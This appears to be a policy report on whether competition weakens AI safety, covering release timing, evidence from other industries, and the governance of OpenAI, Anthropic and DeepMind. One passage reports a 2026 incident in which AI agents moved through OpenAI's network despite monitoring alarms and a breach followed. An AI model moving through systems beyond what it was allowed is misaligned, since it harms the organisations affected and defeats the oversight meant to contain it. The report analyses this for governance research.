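The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025 shows how easily timing can be mistaken for evidence of cause. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 followed within weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped with the release but had not determined its date (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Some customers had already been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had probably finished it before the code red. Some employees reportedly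 wanted to postpone the launch, but their aim was to develop the model further, which is not the same as wanting more safety tests (IBTimes UK, 2025, *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'*).

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 offers evidence on both sides. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about AI agents moving through OpenAI's network, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Another team had noticed some of the same behaviour a month earlier. Haste may have contributed, but staff can also misjudge an unfamiliar warning without thinking about competitors.

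OpenAI slowed down after the incident. It paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run of that type was still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said that its new security measures had caused great cost and delay. Its new monitoring system needs about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. Kahn (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did poorly in safety tests.

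Competition did not prevent these pauses, but they followed a serious breach that had frightened the whole industry. Axios reported that Altman said he had felt it "viscerally". Companies may take less care when nothing has gone wrong recently, even though precautions at that stage could prevent the first accident.

### Expert judgement

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how the panel of 272 experts mentioned earlier rated 24 risks in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which people give their judgements anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave "competitive dynamics", the danger from racing, an average severity of 3.49, tied for the highest on the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies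 and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The experts were more optimistic about what precautions could achieve. They estimated that if governments and companies took practical measures, the chance of a catastrophe would stay above 10% for five of the 24 risks, and competitive dynamics was not one of them.

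The study cannot settle whether competition lowers safety, because its definition of the risk already includes an AI race that makes unsafe releases more likely. The panel judged how much harm such a race would do. Saeri and colleagues cautioned that the percentages summarise what experts believe and are not measured frequencies. Many of the experts, including Han, also co-wrote the study, so it is not wholly independent of the research on AI races.

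### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have measured the effects of competition and financial pressure more directly in older industries, which have many firms and good records of failures.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, especially small ones, tended to have more accidents. This suggests financial pressure can reduce safety. However, accident rates continued to fall after Congress opened the industry to more competition in 1978 by removing controls on fares and routes. Congress kept the safety rules, so an airline could not legally attract customers by skipping required maintenance.

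The best evidence from medicines comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), which found that drugs American regulators approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Staff at the regulator disputed the analysis. If the analysis is right, a fixed date can weaken a review even when the reviewers face no competition, so an AI company's launch dates could do harm whatever the company's reason for setting them.

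English hospitals are a useful comparison because the government changed the rules of competition. In the 1990s hospitals could compete on price, and the economist Carol Propper and colleagues found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks. Buyers could easily see waiting times, but death rates were not public. After reforms in 2006, hospitals competed at fixed prices and patients had better information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that competition under these rules saved lives.

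Competition can also make risk assessors less strict. When the rating agency Fitch won more business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults, according to Becker and Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Bond issuers paid for their own ratings and could switch agencies. AI developers similarly choose which outside evaluators to give access to.

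The comparison with hospitals in the 1990s is the most worrying for AI, because buyers of AI also find safety harder to judge than price or speed. The evidence from airlines suggests that competition harms safety less when every firm has to meet the same enforced standard. Neither industry had as much to gain from winning as AI companies expect to, so these studies are better evidence of whether competition raises or lowers safety in AI than of how much.

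### How strong the causal case is

Competition has probably sometimes brought AI releases forward and left less time for testing. Bard is the clearest example of an effect on timing, and OpenAI staff have described tight schedules in some detail. The evidence that competition has made released models more dangerous is much weaker, because nobody has compared similar releases under strong and weak competition, and shorter tests do not always miss problems. There is no sound estimate of the size of the effect across the industry.

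Better records would help show whether competition lowers safety in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists which outside organisations tested each company's models and what access they had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, so the number of days spent testing can be misleading on its own. Developers could publish, for every major model, when testing began and ended, how much staff time and computing power it used, which planned tests they dropped and which problems remained at release. They should include models that they delayed or cancelled, because a record of releases alone would leave out cases in which caution led them to hold a model back.

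Researchers could use surprise launches by rivals to look for a causal effect. For example, developers who were testing when a rival launched might cut their planned tests from 30 days to 20, while developers testing at quieter times cut theirs from 30 to 27. The surprise launch would then explain about seven of the ten lost days, if the two groups were otherwise similar. Internal records of when and why each company changed its release date would help to check this. An embedded evaluator could collect those records without publishing a company's plans.

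Researchers could fill some of the remaining gaps at little cost by repeating Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment with some participants playing alone for a fixed reward, and with setbacks that take money from bystanders as well as from the player.

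## Whether ownership and control rules withstand investors

Investors are among the people most likely to object when a company gives up speed for safety, since delay costs them money, and they can usually replace the directors. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each tried to write rules that would stop investors from overriding safety. Such rules can determine who appoints and dismisses directors and who can sue them, but they cannot force anyone to invest in the company, supply it with chips or work for it.

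### Six designs

A company can combine several designs, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

| Design | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can veto or sue | When money runs short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by a nonprofit | The nonprofit's board | State attorneys general can sue to protect charitable assets | Investors can demand a new structure in return for new money |
| Capped returns | No change | Investors can enforce their contracts | The company can raise or remove the cap |
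| Public benefit corporation | Stockholders | Stockholders can sue, but the public cannot | Stockholders can vote to drop the status |
| Trust that elects directors | Trustees, for the seats they control | Depends on the trust agreement | Whoever can amend the trust may weaken it |
| Special share for founders | Founders, for the seats they control | Founders can block most stockholder decisions | Founders can trade votes for money |
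| Non-voting shares | Other stockholders | Holders vote only where the law requires it | Investors can bargain through loans and supply contracts |

A cap on returns is meant to make gambles less attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investor who puts in 1 can back a cautious plan that returns 50 for certain, or a reckless one that has a 20% chance of returning 400 and otherwise returns nothing. The reckless plan is worth 80 on average, so the investor prefers it. A cap of 100 reduces that average to 20, and the investor prefers the cautious plan. But a cap has no effect on plans whose returns stay below it. If the cautious plan returned 5 and the reckless one had a 20% chance of returning 40, the investor would still take the gamble, which is worth 8 on average.

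A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty is weak under Delaware law, which covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Courts accept whatever balance the directors strike if they were informed, had no personal stake in the decision and chose something a sensible person could approve. The purpose can also be very broad, and almost any product could fit either of the purposes Anthropic has stated. Willison (2026) found that its first charter promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions changed this to humanity's long-term benefit.

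Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty. Those suing must together own 2% of the shares in a private Delaware company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 therefore made a suit much easier to bring. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so 2% would have been worth about $19 billion. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A charity could buy that many and sue for more attention to safety, but a hedge fund could also sue for more attention to profit.

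Stockholders can also vote to give up a company's status as a public benefit corporation, and since 2020 Delaware has required only a simple majority to do so. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no owners. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but by its own account it received only about $130 million in donations. That was far too little to train the models it planned.

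In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could sell stakes to investors and give shares to staff. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board could own part of the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

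The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for its cap on investors' returns to rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times the investment in ten years.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and agreed in January 2023 to invest about $10 billion more. It had no seat on the board, but it supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models and had a licence to use OpenAI's technology.

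### How OpenAI's board lost

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Some investors looked into suing, Reuters reported, but the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not investors' profits.

The staff stood to lose money from Altman's dismissal because it put a planned sale of their shares in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead the purchase, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to run a new AI team. It was also willing to hire the staff who had threatened to follow them, so they could expect jobs there if they resigned.

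In an invented example, an employee's shares are worth $2 million if Altman returns and $500,000 if he stays away. If the threat to leave raises the chance of his return from 20% to 80%, it raises the expected value of those shares by 60% of $1.5 million, or $900,000. The job at Microsoft removes much of the risk of leaving. An employee with no opinion about safety or Altman might therefore have signed the staff letter for financial reasons.

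If the board had held firm, it would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety could conclude that reinstating Altman was less dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter demanding his return. Within five days the board had agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats.

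It is unclear how far the dispute was about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to investigate, blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the dismissal. Whatever the cause, a board that cannot make a dismissal last would also struggle to impose a long delay that the chief executive and staff opposed.

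### The 2025 restructuring

Investors then pressed OpenAI to restructure by attaching conditions to their funding. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly let investors ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank made $10 billion of a larger investment conditional on OpenAI restructuring by the end of that year.

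OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its nonprofit parent would keep shares in the company but give up control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both attorneys general could go to court to protect the nonprofit's assets, and control of OpenAI was one of the most valuable.

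The final restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The company became a public benefit corporation, and ordinary shares without a cap replaced the old ones. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. Microsoft had about 27%, and staff and other investors had the rest. The attorneys general set these conditions, among others:

- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
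- When directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt a release.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must be people who do not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

Investors therefore got unlimited returns but not control. SoftBank still paid in full, which suggests it cared more about removing the caps on returns than about choosing directors. A weakness of the settlement is that the two boards began with almost the same members, so if the foundation had to overrule the company, most of its directors would be overruling decisions they had made on the company's board.

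In late 2026 OpenAI had still not carried out its postponed stock market listing. A listing could put pressure on its 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. Fortune (2026) quoted one expert who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement, because its structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation. The foundation's control depends partly on how the attorneys general would respond to such a request.

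### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 the company gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to elect some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, and its rules keep them from having a financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect directors but gives it no share of the profits.

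The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. This made it possible to correct mistakes in an untested design, but it could also let investors remove the trust when it became inconvenient. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

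The company's charter seemed to give the trust more protection. One reader concluded in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers while the trust's special stock existed, and that only the trust could agree to convert that stock. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) reported that a later charter also had no provision for other shareholders to override the trust, and reasoned that any such provision had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque.

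From February 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. When loops described the board on 7 October, shortly before the listing, one of those four seats was empty, so directors chosen by the trust held only half of the filled seats. They were Reed Hastings of Netflix, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Stockholders had elected the other three, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could break a tie, so he would have won if the board had split along these lines.

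The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. In late 2026 there were four trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. None is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees, left in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire technical advisers, but they have to recognise when they need them.

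*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a dangerous project that management supported, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with people willing to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This could take weeks, whereas OpenAI's board lost its dispute in days.

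### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. In Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company warned of risks to investors from its governance structure under a separate heading. The structure has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
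| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The general vote elects three directors, so the founders can choose all three. In the filing, Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders vote their special share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of Class A. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry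 date.

Each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares before the listing. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together owned roughly a tenth of the company. They have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with about 2% of the company's value but still 50.1% of the general vote. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, the founders would have had only a limited say after the listing without extra votes.

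Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the founders' voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. It could ask for this because investors were eager to own its stock. A company short of money would have had to offer investors more power, as OpenAI's history suggests.

The new structure also changes who could defeat the trust. Before the listing, critics worried that a supermajority of investors could do so. Now an outside investor cannot win a general vote without the founders, however many shares it buys. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A similar coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when staff with valuable shares sided with a popular chief executive. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than most, but they too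 would lose money if the trust imposed a long delay.

Mowshowitz also criticised how Anthropic described its mission to investors. He thought the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic told investors that it would not limit the pace of its development alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to help build better AI. These statements matter legally because investors may sue a company that sacrifices profits for safety without having clearly warned them. A mild warning could therefore make a costly pause harder to defend.

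### What the listing changed

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that, after the banks bought extra shares and seven technology companies bought $26 billion of stock privately, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion.

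This money makes Anthropic less dependent on its investors for a while. It had contracts to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. The proceeds alone would cover nearly 20 months of payments at that rate. But its commitments over a longer period came to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. Anthropic can pay for them only if its revenue grows very quickly or investors provide much more money.

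Suppliers can apply pressure through contracts even if their shares carry no votes. Zinner reported that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but that neither had a say in general votes. Contracts with these and other suppliers determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a three-month safety pause made Anthropic miss such a target, the company could lose financing as well as sales. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its rights in this way.

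A stock market listing also lets staff see how each decision affects their wealth. When a private company delays a product, employees may not learn the effect on their shares until the next funding round, whereas Anthropic's employees can look up the share price the same day.

The main safety benefit of listing is disclosure. A listed company has to publish its finances and main risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The filing revealed far more about who controls Anthropic than the public knew before. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company also assesses its own progress towards its mission, and the trust comments at the end. Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year. The trustees can use their comments to disagree in public, although the company publishes the report.

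### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind had less protection than OpenAI or Anthropic because it sold itself to a large company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 for a reported £400 million. At the founders' request, Google agreed to an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology, but it never disclosed the board's members.

DeepMind's founders tried for several years to win more legal independence from Google. They discussed a nonprofit-style structure without ordinary shareholders. According to the Wall Street Journal, they argued that a single company should not control very powerful AI. The newspaper reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent, Alphabet, wrote off a £1.1 billion debt that year. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory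 to form Google DeepMind.

Google DeepMind's leaders can still argue for caution, but Google can overrule them without changing a charter or dismissing a trustee. Alphabet's outside investors have little formal power either, because Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes. This protection from investors does not guarantee safety, since Page and Brin are as free to race competitors as they are to accept lower profits for the sake of caution.

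Alphabet's ownership of Google DeepMind has one advantage for safety. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and can pay for a delay out of its profits, whereas a company that sells only AI may have to raise more money. But Alphabet's wealth doesn't oblige anyone to be cautious.

### Do the designs work?

The best evidence that ownership rules can hold comes from outside AI. Foundations control several large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that such companies borrow less, replace their managers less often and survive longer than other companies. A foundation also controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and in 2025 it had about 28% of the shares but 77% of the votes. That October, it disagreed with the company's board over how quickly to change the board's membership. The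 chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair took over as chair of the company.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted better commercial results, so its victory did not require anyone to give up profits for safety. It also had an advantage over OpenAI's board because a drug company keeps its patents and factories if its scientists leave. In 2023 most of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could leave together, and Microsoft already had a licence to the technology.

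The strongest case in AI of control rules withstanding investors is OpenAI, where the nonprofit kept control. Investors with billions of dollars wanted a simpler company, and OpenAI's leaders announced a plan to end the nonprofit's control. They dropped the plan because OpenAI had started as a charity and public officials could enforce the charity's rights. Anthropic is a business, so its trust lacks that protection. The trust agreement lets the company and some long-term stockholders enforce its terms, but they may be the people the trust is supposed to restrain.

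Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands is weaker evidence because the company's founders led it and the trust did not have to overrule anyone. Anthropic lost business over the refusal but still raised $65 billion in May 2026, so investors did not make it back down.

Those who think these structures have little practical effect can point to the events of 2023 and to the profit caps that OpenAI first loosened and then removed. Ben & Jerry's is a similar case. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it took control of the business but agreed to give an independent board authority to protect the brand's social mission. In 2022 that board went to court to stop Unilever from selling the brand's Israeli business to a local company, and a judge refused to block the sale.

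According to the Harvard Law School paper covered by Fortune, Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but does not resolve the conflict between mission and money. OpenAI's foundation has outside enforcers but shares directors with the company it oversees. Anthropic's trustees are separate from its management, but founders and staff can overrule them.

### Directors who answer to nobody

Protecting directors from investors also protects bad directors. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the public has no vote on them. If the trustees became careless, or too friendly with the founders, investors could not replace them. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel made a related argument in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), that a founder's special votes become harder to justify as the founder's skills become outdated and their financial stake shrinks. They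 recommended that such votes expire unless other shareholders renew them. Anthropic's founders plan to give away most of their shares and keep their votes, so the argument applies especially strongly to them.

Investors are sometimes a check on recklessness. A pension fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies would lose money if one AI company caused a disaster that damaged the whole economy, so it might want more caution than the founders do.

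Lichtenberg cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that American technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes, so the votes may not have caused the better results. The figures also do not measure harm to people who own no shares.

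Making the trustees answer to someone else is a better solution than giving power back to investors. A public official could have the right to sue them if they ignored their duties, as attorneys general can with OpenAI's foundation. An outside body, such as a scientific academy, could appoint one or two trustees. Trustees could also publish their reasons whenever they appointed a director or chose not to act on a serious warning. Each of these measures would give outsiders some influence over the trust without letting stockholders remove it for costing them money.

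### What a real test would look like

The clearest test of ownership and control rules would be a costly safety delay that an independent board or trust imposed against the wishes of management and investors. No board or trust at an AI company is publicly known to have imposed such a delay and made it last. Suppose Anthropic's trust-appointed directors postponed a model for six months over Amodei's objections, at a cost of several billion dollars. The structure would have held if the delay ran its full course, the directors kept their seats and nobody rewrote the rules afterwards.

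A trust that has not yet overruled management could be either effective or powerless. Powerless trustees would leave the same record as an effective trust that rarely needed to intervene. If an effective trust needed to overrule management in only one year out of 20, it would have a 77% chance of going five years without doing so.

Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models partly tests whether its ownership and control rules can withstand investors. The pause came within days of the listing, when a fall in the share price would have been especially embarrassing. But the people who run the company also control its general vote, so the pause tests their own commitment more than the trust's power. It will be a better test if it lasts long enough for the company to lose customers and the founders disagree about whether to continue.

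Buyers of Anthropic's shares evidently did not expect the trust to cost them much. On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell the shares for between $70 and $78. It sold them for $83 (Anthropic, 2026), and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November. Buyers may have thought that safety would be good for business, or that the trust would never use its power.

Before a crisis, companies could publish the exact votes needed to change a trust or foundation's powers, and fill empty seats promptly. Contracts with suppliers could exclude safety pauses from revenue targets so that a pause would not cut off financing. A company could weaken the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board by promising to buy some of its employees' shares at a fixed price if an independent board ordered a pause. If it set aside $5 billion for these purchases, staff who needed the money could sell without having to defeat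 the board.

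## Whether safety staff and outside evaluators can stop a release

Directors and trustees meet only occasionally, but an AI company decides every week which tests to run, which results are alarming and whether to delay a launch. The people who make those decisions usually work for managers who want to launch. Banks and other companies have found ways to give more cautious people a say, and AI developers have begun to copy them.

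### The three lines of defence

Many companies divide responsibility for risk among three groups, an arrangement that risk managers call the three lines of defence. The teams that make a product are responsible for managing its risks. A separate risk team advises them and challenges their decisions. Internal audit, a department independent of management, checks whether the other two groups are doing their jobs properly and reports to the board of directors. The arrangement became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew of it said their organisation followed it.

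*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI developers could apply the three lines of defense model. Senior researchers would be responsible for the risks of the models they build. A chief risk officer would run the risk function, with help from lawyers. Large technology companies would add AI specialists to their internal audit departments, which often neglect AI's risks to society, and smaller laboratories would have to create an internal audit department.

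*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) made a fuller case for internal audit. Part-time directors depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A chief auditor tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's estimate of how serious a risk is. Auditors could look for tests that a developer never ran, or for results that the model's builders had interpreted too favourably. They could also check whether the developer was following its safety framework, because pausing under such a framework is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are good enough.

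There is little evidence that the three lines of defence reduce risk, and Schuett found no good study of the question. A survey of 37 chief auditors in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, but their perceptions may not be accurate. Critics also say that putting several people in charge of a risk leaves nobody really responsible for it.

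Extra checks help less when they rely on the same information. Suppose three groups each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If they investigate independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all read the same misleading test report, that chance could be close to 20%.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares what auditors might examine. Checking the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the results go out of date quickly as people find new ways around its safeguards. Checking who may approve or override a release is cheaper, and the results stay valid for longer. The paper also cites an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, a company could release three between annual audits.

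Companies have some freedom over whether to have internal auditors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign it to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and reporting to the board, but lets them choose who. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed its shares, does not.

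### One release, step by step

A hypothetical company plans to release a model on 1 June. Its safety framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can complete at least half of a set of simulated cyberattacks. In early May the product team reports that the model completed 45% of them.

The risk staff ask how the team ran the test and learn that the model had only one attempt at each attack, whereas a real attacker could keep trying. With five attempts, the model completes 62% of the attacks, so the chief risk officer recommends a three-week delay to add safeguards. The chief executive, who knows that a rival will launch in mid-June, can accept or overrule the recommendation.

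Internal auditors do not normally approve individual releases. But if they had reviewed the testing method in March, they could have warned the board that single attempts understate the danger. As Schuett described it, the board might then investigate and have the company repeat its tests, which could delay a release by weeks or months. The board's safety committee could also order a delay in May if it had the power and heard about the 62% in time.

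| Who | What they can do | Where pressure enters |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Ask for a later launch | Its bonuses and reputation depend on launching, and it chooses how to run the tests |
| Risk function | Recommend a delay, or block the release if it has a veto | The chief executive controls its budget and its head's career |
| Chief executive | Approve or delay | Investors, customers and rivals' launches |
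| Internal audit | Report weak tests to the board | Managers can delay answers or befriend the auditors |
| Board safety committee | Order a delay, if its rules allow it | It relies on executives for information and may hear too late |
| Outside evaluator | Warn the company and perhaps the public | The company grants access and may remove parts of the report |

### Who can say no

Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation about a release, OpenAI's leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. A release that the leaders approve therefore goes ahead unless the board acts. If releases needed the board's approval, a director who was unsure or lacked information could withhold consent.

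Anthropic's 2024 framework required both the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve the release of a model that might be dangerous. Making specific people responsible makes it harder to blame a committee later, but it does not make those people independent. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders, each of whom held shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

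OpenAI set up the best-known board safety committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member until that September. Under the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general, the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. He told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but would not say whether it ever had.

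A company can also bypass a safety board. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine, without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. An approval rule needs to cover public tests, releases through partners and internal use as well as the official launch.

The way managers are paid can make them more willing to listen to safety concerns. In the earlier example, the manager would prefer to test for another month only if an incident would cost them more than 80, and they expected it to cost them 20. If the company held back 70 of their pay for three years and cancelled it after a serious incident, they would lose 90, so they would prefer to test. Microsoft took a step in this direction in 2024, when it began to base part of its top executives' bonuses on cybersecurity.

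Safety bonuses can reward good statistics instead of safety. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. The rig's owner, Transocean, still gave its executives safety bonuses for that year, because its overall accident figures had been good. AI companies have few accidents to count, and bonuses based on those counts could easily reward staff for not reporting accidents. A board could instead base bonuses on whether managers ran the planned tests and fixed the problems they found.

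Safety teams also need resources that a product team cannot take away before a launch. In 2023, OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, an amount that would be 4% of the total if the company's computing power grew fivefold. A firmer promise would reserve a share of all computing power, including future additions, and require the board's consent to reduce that share.

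### The 2024 resignations and the right to warn

Staff who cannot stop a release can resign. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the safety team they had led. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. In August, he estimated that nearly half of the about 30 staff working on long-term risks had gone. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on whether it was ready for AGI, left in October.

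These resignations drew attention to OpenAI's exit terms, which the company then changed. OpenAI also announced its safety committee within two weeks of Leike's departure. But the resignations are not known to have delayed the release of any model. A resignation also removes one of the people most likely to object to a later release.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them came from legal conduct. They asked companies to let staff criticise them, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish employees who went public after other methods had failed.

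Giving safety staff a direct route to the board is not enough if they risk their jobs by using it. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. Aschenbrenner said that the company had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo about its weak security, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising these concerns.

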